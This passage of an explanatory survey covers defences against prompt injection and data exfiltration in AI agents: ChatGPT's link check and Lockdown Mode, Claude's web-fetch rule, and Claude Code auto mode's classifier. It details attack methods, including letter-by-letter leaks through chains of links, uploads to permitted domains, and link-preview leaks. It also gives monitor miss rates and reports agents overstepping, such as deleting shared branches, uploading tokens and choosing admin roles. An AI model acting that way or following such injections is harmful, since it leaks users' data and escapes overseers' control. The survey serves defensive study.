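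OpenAI gives no detection rates to support this. The 50 per cent figure is how often the attack worked on ChatGPT, not how often a filter missed it. Rahman and Kim's detector caught all their disguised attacks without judging anyone's honesty, because it only looked for requests to pass on a secret. But in a personnel department, where colleagues ask each other for employee data every day, such a detector would probably raise constant false alarms. OpenAI's argument is most convincing in settings like this, where honest and dishonest senders ask for the same things.

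OpenAI objects to relying on input filters alone, but it still uses several layers of defence. It compares an agent to a customer service employee who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie about a missing refund, and the employee won't catch them all, so the company limits refunds to keep the loss from a successful lie small. Private data is harder to limit this way, because one request can contain a whole customer record. OpenAI therefore tries to control whether the request is sent at all.

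### The link check in ChatGPT

Websites commonly log the full addresses that visitors request, so an attacker can steal data by getting an agent to add it to the end of a web address, as in EchoLeak.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a check against this kind of leak. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds public web pages and records their addresses, as a search engine does. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, ChatGPT may load it. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning.

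An injection might tell the mail assistant to open the attacker's site with a customer's account number at the end of the address. Only someone who already had the number could have published that address, so the index almost certainly doesn't contain it. The index usually does contain a news article's address. The design depends on the crawler having no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it collected addresses from conversations, an address containing private data could enter the index and later pass the check.

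Encoding the account number doesn't get past this check, because an address with the encoded number in it is just as new as one with the plain number. ROT13 encoding did get past Rahman and Kim's decoding guard.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but judged it insufficient. Many legitimate sites have redirects, which can forward a request to an attacker's site. A strict list would also cause frequent false alarms, because people visit many lesser-known sites, and users would learn to click through the warnings. The link check makes redirects less useful to an attacker, because an address that was already public contains no private data to forward.

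ChatGPT's earlier protection allowed images to load from any address under a domain that Microsoft uses for cloud storage. Anyone can open a storage account there and turn on logging, so an attacker could collect data from the account's log. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes this flaw, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Rehberger had first reported leaks through images to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added its first protection that December, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

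### What the user sees, and what still gets through

For an unverified link, ChatGPT can show a warning, headed "Check this link is safe", that the link may share data from the conversation with another site. The warning includes the address, which the user can copy or open. OpenAI says in the March article that the same protection covers page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas web browser and searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations.

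The warning helps most when the user can recognise the data being sent. A customer's account number at the end of an address is easy to spot, but once encoded it looks like the meaningless strings in many ordinary links. The software still correctly identifies the address as new, but the user must decide whether to allow it and may have no way to tell whether it is safe.

OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak user-specific data through the URL itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or instructions to the model. Embrace The Red adds that the check works only where OpenAI's developers have built it in. They had left the earlier protection out of the macOS and iOS apps.

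Data can also leak when every address the agent opens is in the index. The attacker assigns one public page to each letter and digit, 36 in all, and injects an instruction to open the pages that spell out a secret. The order of the visits reveals the secret, even though no address contains private data. A website of moderate size probably has 36 pages in the index already. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, and OpenAI's technical paper on the link check also discusses it.

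Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT should never request the same page twice in a session, either by keeping a copy or by refusing the second visit. If an agent tried to spell "Anna", the attacker would then see only one visit for A and one for N. This would make the attack harder but wouldn't stop it, because the attacker could prepare a separate page for each letter in each position. No page would then need a second visit, and the requests could arrive in any order. A ten-letter name would require 260 indexed pages.

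An agent can leak some secrets by opening a single page. For example, an injection could tell the agent to open a certain public article only if the company plans layoffs. An attacker who saw a visit at the right time would learn that layoffs are planned.

### Lockdown Mode

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a stricter optional setting for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. The setting was first available on ChatGPT's plans for companies, schools and healthcare, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

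In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request out of OpenAI's network. Even if an attacker gets ChatGPT to spell out a secret through its choice of indexed pages, the attacker learns nothing because their site receives no visits. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the other changes.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only, which may be missing or out of date |
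| Images | ChatGPT doesn't fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary replies; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Users can't allow generated code to reach the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can use uploaded ones |
| Memory, uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
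| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

These restrictions are fixed, so an attacker can't talk a model into lifting them. Willison (2026) welcomes this, but infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. In the same post, Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who says that the mode reduces functionality but that this is worthwhile for people at higher risk.

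OpenAI says Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads. An injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong.

Connected apps, such as a mail service, are the hardest to restrict because companies often want ChatGPT to work in them. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes to them, where either conflicts with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the effect of each action. Reading a file through a trusted app is less likely to leak data, although it can bring sensitive data into the conversation. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI advises against it unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. For example, a note in a calendar is exposed if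 an outsider has access to that calendar.

By this standard, an administrator should turn off the mail assistant's send tool, since it could send emails to an attacker. The assistant could still draft an answer for the employee to send. The firm would lose some automation, but the employee would have a chance to notice a strange recipient.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way past Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's HTML preview, which displays web code as a finished page. The preview runs in a sandbox, but a popup window could escape from it. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), specially written content could use the flaw to leak chat data. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes the exposed data as the user's entire chat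 history. Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026 and that Check Point confirmed the fix. The restriction on browsing did not prevent the leak because the data left through a part of the program with its own network access.

### Claude's rule for opening web pages

Claude opens web pages with a tool called web fetch, which restricts addresses based on where they came from, whether or not they are public. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct addresses itself and may open only those that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in a user's message or in search results. If Claude follows an injected instruction to add a customer's account number to an address and open the result, the tool blocks the request because that address appears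 nowhere in the conversation.

Claude's rule is much easier to build than OpenAI's. OpenAI needs an index of a large part of the web, but a developer can enforce Claude's rule by comparing the requested address with the text of the conversation. It also works for pages too new or obscure to be in an index, as long as the user supplies the address.

The drawback is that outsiders write part of the conversation. Willison points out in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that many applications paste outside text into what the model receives as the user's message. The developer version of web fetch also accepts addresses from the results of other tools, so in the mail task Claude could open a link that a stranger had put in an email. But the stranger wrote that link before Claude read the customer's file, so it can't contain the account number. Willison therefore regards the ban on addresses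 that Claude composes itself as the most protective part of the rule.

Developers can add a list of permitted domains or a maximum number of page visits. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and recommends using the tool only in trusted settings or with data that isn't sensitive.

### How links leaked a name one letter at a time

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, July 2026) describes a way to get data past this rule in the ordinary Claude chat app. Claude keeps a summary of a user's past conversations and can search them, so even in a new chat it may have a great deal of information about the user.

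Paul first asked Claude to open an address that ended in Paul's name, and the tool blocked the request. But the tool did accept links on pages Claude had already opened, so that Claude could move around a website. Paul built a site whose first page linked to one page for each letter. Each of those pages linked to another full set of letters, and the server created new pages as Claude reached them. When asked to spell Paul's name, Claude followed the links letter by letter. The server's log then contained the whole name, even though Claude had composed none of the addresses.

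In that first trial, Claude was following an open request. A real theft required the website to get Claude to spell out the data without the user asking, and Paul's simpler injections didn't do this reliably. The successful version looked like a coffee shop's website with a security check that asked AI assistants to identify their users. It obtained Paul's name, employer and home town. According to Willison (2026), the site showed the false check only to Claude, so a user opening the same page would have been unlikely to notice anything.

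Paul had never told Claude his home town, and Claude guessed it from the name of a school programming event, according to *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post by אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם that analyses the attack. A DLP system that matched outgoing data against the user's stored records could have missed the town, because no record contained it.

How much one request can reveal depends on how many links there are to choose from. A choice among *N* equally likely links carries log2(*N*) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 26 links, each request carries log2(26), or about 4.7, bits. A random ten-letter name holds about 47 bits and takes ten requests to send, not counting the one that opens the site's first page. Paul's pages also had a link for a hyphen, which raises the amount to about 4.75 bits per request.

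A page with more links leaks data faster. With 1,000 links, each request carries almost 10 bits, so five requests are enough to leak the ten-letter name. If the links are labeled 000 to 999, five requests can also leak the first fifteen digits of a payment card number, and the attacker can calculate the last digit from the checksum.

This limits what a developer gains from capping page visits. Anthropic sets no default cap. The first page counts towards the cap, so a cap of six would have cut Paul's name off after five letters, but the same cap would let the card number out through the larger pages.

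Searching the requests for private data would also have been a poor defence against Paul's site. Each address was one letter longer than the one before, so a filter might not have recognised the name until the last address, when the attacker already had all but one letter.

Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting Claude follow links that it finds in fetched pages. It did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. With this change, Claude can't read through a manual with one chapter per page unless the user or a search supplies each address. Claude's choice among search results can still carry information, but far less. A choice among ten results carries at most about 3.3 bits, and only if the attacker controls all ten pages.

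*The Read-Only Lie* proposes two less restrictive fixes. The first is to let Claude follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation, but a user who sends Claude to the attacker's site would still be exposed. The second is to have software look for a series of requests in which each address is one character longer than the last. But numbered pages in ordinary manuals can look similar, and an attacker could avoid the pattern by giving the pages unrelated names.

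### Four leaks through permitted destinations

ChatGPT's link check and Claude's web-fetch rule both apply to exact URLs, while other agents, including some Anthropic products, allow whole sites. EchoLeak had already shown that a trusted site can forward data to an attacker, and four later cases show other ways that limiting an agent to permitted destinations can fail to protect data.

**Claude Cowork, January 2026.** Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's own files. It runs code in a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer, which can reach very few sites. One of them is Anthropic's own service for developers, where customers can store files. Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes an attack through that service. Hidden text in a document contained instructions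 for Claude to upload the user's largest file, along with the access key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude uploaded a loan document, and nobody had to approve the transfer. This test used Claude Haiku, a small model. In another test, the stronger Opus 4.5 sent out customer records.

Rehberger had reported the same route in Claude's chat app before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recommends that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would have stopped the upload, because the file went to somebody else's account on a permitted site. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was changing the virtual machine to restrict access to files. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes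 another attack, which combined the same route with a redirect on one of Anthropic's own websites.

**Superhuman, January 2026.** Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant. Its content security policy allowed images to load from the Google domain that hosts online documents. Google Forms uses the same domain and can save data contained in the address of a request, so permission to load images also allowed data to be sent to a form. According to Willison, when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form, including financial, legal and medical information. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

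**Salesforce, September 2025.** Companies use Salesforce's software to keep track of customers, and its Agentforce assistant answers questions about them. Sasi Levi and the security company Noma Security planted instructions through a public contact form for potential customers. When an employee asked the assistant about the submission, it added customers' email addresses to the URL of an image. The image's domain was on Salesforce's list of permitted sites, but its registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and then blocked the assistant from producing links to untrusted sites. The domain may have been safe when Salesforce listed it, so a company also has to check regularly who owns the domains it trusts.

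In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. An injection could make the agent include images from outside sites in an email and put private data into the image addresses. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the images, which sent the data to those sites. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can also create download links that need no password, so a leaked link could give the attacker a whole file. A check on the recipient would not have stopped this, because the email was addressed to the user.

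Messaging apps can cause the same problem faster. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that Slack, Telegram and similar services fetch a preview of any link in a message. If an injected agent replies with a link that contains private data, the app sends the data to the attacker as soon as the reply appears, before anyone clicks. The open-source agent OpenClaw was exposed to this with Telegram's default settings. A single setting turns the previews off, but the agent's developer has to know that the app fetches links automatically.

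### What outbound limits leave uncovered

Like the minimizer, a rule about destinations can't remove text the agent has already read. When OpenAI's link check blocks an address, it can prompt the agent to find another way to continue while the attacker's text is still in the agent's context. An injection could list several routes, and an agent that had accepted its instructions might try each in turn.

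A limit on outgoing requests wouldn't stop an injection from damaging the user's own files. Cowork works on files in the user's folders, so planted instructions could make it overwrite a contract without sending anything. To protect the contract, the user would need a backup or a rule about which files the agent may change.

An attacker can also use the agent to trick the user into acting. Suppose an employee turns on Lockdown Mode, uploads a supplier's invoice and asks ChatGPT where to send the payment. Hidden text in the invoice could make ChatGPT answer with the attacker's account number. The employee might then pay the attacker through the bank's own website, where OpenAI's restrictions don't apply.

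## Claude Code auto mode: one check for what the agent reads, another for what it does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, so it can delete a colleague's work or damage a live database without sending data to anyone. It originally asked the user before nearly every such step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and people who have to approve so many eventually stop reading them closely. Users could also turn the requests off, which removed the protection.

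Auto mode, Anthropic's compromise, uses a probe to scan incoming tool results for prompt injection and a classifier to replace the person who would otherwise approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March, and all users could turn it on from 10 July.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic keeps a log of cases where its agents misbehaved while working for its staff. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In others, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. No attacker was involved. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it is working on the user's task but takes a step the user didn't authorise.

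Overeager behaviour is one of four reasons that Anthropic gives for a dangerous action:

| Reason | Example | Inbound probe | Outbound classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent uses an access key it happened to find | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Honest mistake | The agent deletes a shared resource that it took for a test copy | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Prompt injection | A web page tells the agent to send out a file of passwords | Applies | Applies |
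| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | Doesn't apply | Applies |

The probe can help only with injection, because in the other three cases the tool results contain nothing for it to find. The classifier can block a dangerous action whatever its cause, but it probably doesn't handle all four causes equally well. Anthropic tuned the classifier on overeager actions and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples, and wrote in March that it did not see misaligned models in practice.

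### Inbound: a warning instead of a deletion

The probe scans files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before the model reads them. If text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software adds a warning to the model's context that the text is suspect and that the agent should keep to what the user asked for.

The suspicious text stays in the context, whereas the sanitizer would have deleted it. A false alarm therefore does little harm, because the agent still has the whole file. But a warning protects the user only if the model acts on it. Anthropic gives no miss rate or false positive rate for the probe, so the published results by stage cover only the classifier.

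### Which actions the classifier judges

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, where the user can review and undo the changes. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier. Users can approve specific commands in advance, such as a code formatter, but auto mode suspends any approval broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

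The classifier is a language model with fixed instructions. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and is now usually Sonnet 5, according to the product documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Its instructions require it to judge what a command would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier must evaluate the script's contents. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logs and skipping a review. Companies can add rules and list the services they trust.

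The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. In one case Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The classifier should block this, because the job may belong to someone else. It should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission to make the fix.

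The classifier's approval of a network address lasts only until new content enters the conversation. Claude Code then checks the address again, presumably because the new content could contain an injection.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

In the original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the tool results and all of the agent's prose, including its reasons for a call.

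Removing the tool results protects the classifier from injection, since an attacker's text normally arrives in them. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". If the agent obeys, the classifier receives the user's request and a call that sends passwords to an outside address, which the user never asked for. It can block the call without knowing about the file. The outbound checks in EchoLeak had no information about the attacker's email either, but unlike this classifier, they had no user request to compare the reply with.

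Removing the agent's prose keeps it from leading the classifier to allow an action it should block. An agent might write that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, or that a folder is certainly its own, and a classifier that read this might treat the claim as true. When Anthropic included the prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the prose and tool results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

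Some outside text can still reach the classifier. An agent may copy an attacker's words into a command, and the classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing project instructions that the user may not have written. Because the classifier ignores the agent's prose, it also misses any bad intention the agent reveals there while its actions look harmless. Anthropic leaves such cases to separate monitoring of the model's reasoning.

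The main drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value in a tool call came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up. The classifier can't check the list because it doesn't receive tool results. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for protection against injection.

A command can specify the folder to delete through a variable whose value came from an earlier command's output. The classifier never received that output, so it can't tell which folder the command would delete. According to Anthropic, a later rule therefore blocks certain forced deletions of this kind until the user names the folder or the agent writes out its full path. With the path written out, the classifier can judge whether deleting that folder is acceptable, but it still can't tell how the agent chose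 it.

Anthropic has since started giving the classifier some facts that Claude Code collects itself, which the agent can't slant because it doesn't write them. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any unsaved work and passes the answer to the classifier. Before the agent uploads code, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

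After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic's main change was to add extra context of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

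### Results by stage

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only yes or no on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, a second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
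|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage flagged, so it can lift a block but can't add one. It can therefore only reduce false positives and increase misses. At these rates, 10,000 harmless calls would result in about 850 false blocks after the first stage and 40 after the second. The second stage also let through 39 of the 982 exfiltration attempts and about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

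Overeager actions are harder to judge because the user did ask for something similar. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct these errors, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

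The 17 per cent is a rough estimate, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The usual statistical formula gives a range of about 9 to 30 per cent for the true rate. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission requests, but arguably a step back for those who read every request carefully.

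### False blocks over a long session

If the classifier judges 200 harmless calls in one session and its errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent gives about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996^200). With the first stage alone, the user could expect about 17 false blocks.

If a block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail because of a false block. Auto mode instead returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false block, the agent then usually needs one extra attempt. In March the denial came with a reason, but in newer versions it is usually just the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". This gives the agent less help in finding an alternative or, if it has been hijacked, in rewording the blocked call.

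Actual sessions may be shorter than 200 classified calls. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, justified or not. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, false positives alone would produce that share if each session had about 26 classified calls.

Letting the agent continue after a denial also gives a hijacked agent repeated chances to get past the classifier. Auto mode therefore pauses after three denials in a row or twenty in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

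An agent's second attempt at a task usually resembles its first, so a classifier that wrongly blocks one may well block the other. If false blocks were independent, they would almost never trigger the first limit, because the chance that three particular harmless calls in a row are all blocked would be 0.004^3, or about one in 16 million. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

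Some sessions run without a user to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such a session when it reached a limit. According to later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Letting it continue avoids losing hours of work to a few false blocks, but also lets a hijacked agent keep trying unsupervised.

### When two miss rates can be multiplied

To succeed, an injection has to get past the probe, steer the agent, and lead to a tool call that the classifier rates as safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic argues that getting past both checks is much harder than getting past either one, but gives no figure for the two combined.

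Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of injections that get past both checks only if the checks fail independently. If the probe misses 20 per cent of injections and the classifier misses 5.7 per cent of the actions they lead to, multiplying gives 1.1 per cent. But the classifier may miss more of the actions caused by the particular injections that the probe missed. If it misses 25 per cent of those, 5 per cent of injections get past both checks.

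Withholding tool results from the classifier makes the two checks' failures more independent, because wording that gets past the probe never reaches the classifier directly. Both checks can still fail for the same reason, such as when an injection closely fits the user's task. The injection then looks like ordinary content to the probe, and the action it leads to may resemble what the user asked for.

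Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often the probe and the classifier miss the same attacks, but it has for the classifier and human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

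The testers and auto mode both missed 110 commands, compared with the roughly 100 expected if they had failed independently. The testers caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of the 116 that it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed were therefore also harder for people to catch, and a human reviewer would have added less protection than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

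The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. The study may overstate how careless people are in practice, because the testers were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects and had less to lose than most programmers.

### Handing work to subagents

Claude Code can pass part of a task to a subagent, another agent that works separately and reports back. The subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, which is a problem for a classifier that relies on the user's messages. If the main agent decides on its own to delete some old branches and delegates the work, the deletion looks like the user's order to the subagent's classifier.

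Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare the task with the real user's messages, and can refuse it then. The classifier then judges each of the subagent's actions as usual. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.178 did not check the task in advance, although the March article says auto mode does.

When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a subagent with a harmless task may have read an injection while working. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still gives them to the main agent. As in the rest of auto mode, Claude Code can block what the main agent sends out but only adds a warning to what comes back. The review examines the subagent's actions, so it could miss a false answer that the subagent took from a web page and returned without doing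 anything suspicious.

### Auto mode as the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, it is the default on every plan in interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's current documentation. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps.

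Besides the study with testers, Anthropic supports this decision with data from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their tasks were.

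Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, so there was almost nothing for it to stop. The attacks were also optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, not against auto mode. An automatic reviewer made a clearer difference in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's own review mode.

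The models have become more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the main results of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

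As injections succeed less often, more of the classifier's value comes from stopping harm that no attacker caused. Anthropic describes three such cases from its own staff's sessions. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped Claude in all three cases, none of which involved an injection for the inbound probe to detect.

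According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in small trials in August 2026. Anthropic reportedly replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access.

Anthropic's documentation also recommends fixed rules where a user needs certainty. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block any attempt to upload code, even if its other rules would allow it. But it looks for this instruction in the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A rule in the settings file stays in force however long the session lasts.

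## The same checks in both directions: filters for content, secrets and agent-to-agent messages

Auto mode uses a different check in each direction, but some material should be blocked both coming in and going out. Access keys are the clearest example. A model that never receives a key can't leak it, even if an attacker manipulates the model, and a key that does reach the model still shouldn't go out in a web request.

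### Redacting secrets on the way in and on the way out

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for the open-source agent OpenClaw that redacts secrets in both directions. Before a tool runs, software compares the tool's arguments with a library of patterns for access keys, passwords and similar credentials. It replaces each match with a label for its type, such as AWS_ACCESS_KEY_REDACTED. It applies the same library to the tool's result before the model reads it.

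Suppose a coding agent opens a settings file that contains a key for Amazon's cloud service. An inbound filter replaces the key with a label before the model receives the file. A web page that the agent reads later may contain instructions to send the key in plain text, in ROT13 or in four pieces, but the model has only the label. Inbound redaction therefore protects against leaks that outbound checks have missed, such as the image address in EchoLeak and the encoding that got past Rahman and Kim's decoding guard.

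The outbound pass catches keys that reached the model some other way, for instance in the user's message. It adds little for keys that the inbound pass missed, because both passes use the same patterns. A company's internal keys get through in both directions if their format isn't in the library. The default library doesn't cover personal data either, so it would miss the bank details in the mail task.

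A key can also leak without reaching the model. In the paper's example attack, a blog post contains instructions for the agent to run a command that reads the user's SSH key (which gives access to other computers) and sends it to the attacker's site. The command contains the name of the key file but not the key, so the redaction software finds nothing to remove. ClawGuard blocks the command with separate outbound rules, one against running shell commands during this task and another against opening the folder that holds the key.

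Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models. Where attackers had hidden instructions in web pages and other ordinary content, the models prevented at least 92.8 per cent of attacks without ClawGuard. Instructions in tool descriptions and in skills, which are packages of guidance that users install, were more dangerous. On three benchmarks of such attacks, ClawGuard raised the average share prevented from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent, from 62.1 to 89.5 and from 75.9 to 94.2. The researchers didn't test redaction separately. Many of the attacks were meant to trigger unauthorised actions rather than steal keys, so the rules on commands, files and addresses probably account for most of the improvement.

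### When the task needs the secret

In another of the paper's examples, a user supplies an OpenAI key and asks for a script that calls OpenAI's service. The script comes back with the label in place of the key, and the user has the small inconvenience of filling in the real key before running it. But if the agent has to run the script itself, OpenAI's service will reject the label. An agent troubleshooting a failed login can't notice a typo in a password it isn't allowed to see. If an agent changes one line of a settings file and writes the whole file back, the label could overwrite a working key.

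Some redactions would also remove text that isn't secret. One default pattern treats whatever follows "password=" in a settings file as a password, but many such files contain a line like "password=${DB_PASSWORD}", which only refers to a value stored elsewhere. With that reference removed, the agent couldn't tell where the program gets its password.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by replacing the key with a placeholder, as with the bank details in the mail task. The software then performs opposite operations in the two directions, removing the key from inputs and restoring it in outputs. It must also check which tool and address will receive the key. Using the same filter in both directions is simpler, but it suits only tasks that the agent can complete without the secret.

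ClawGuard moderately reduced how many ordinary tasks agents completed. On average, they kept 87.4 per cent of their usual task completion when nobody was available to approve doubtful actions, and 95.1 per cent with up to three approvals per task. The losses were largest on web tasks, where agents needed approval more often. These figures again cover the whole system.

### When one agent's output is another agent's input

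A message between two agents is the sender's output and the receiver's input, so one injection check can cover both. Checking at the sender has an advantage if the message goes to several agents, or to another company's agent that may have no guardrail.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed how an injection can spread between email assistants. The attacker's email contains instructions to copy its text into the reply and to do something harmful. The assistant stores the email and later retrieves it while drafting another message. The draft then carries both instructions to the next person's assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the researchers tested this in a controlled environment with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The attack disclosed private data to other users along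 the chain, not necessarily to the original attacker.

In January 2025, Cohen and colleagues posted a second version of the study, which included a detector called Virtual Donkey. It compares an outgoing message with the material the assistant retrieved and raises an alarm if the two are too similar, because a self-copying instruction has to reproduce itself in the output. On the study's own test data, it caught every copy and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless messages.

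The detector depends on the copy resembling the original, but an instruction can spread in new words. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a later public detector from the same line of research, on chains of three email agents. The first agent read a planted record with instructions to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Each agent received a new ticket number, so it couldn't succeed by copying an earlier answer. Xiao counted an output as spreading the instruction only if both later agents did the sum correctly.

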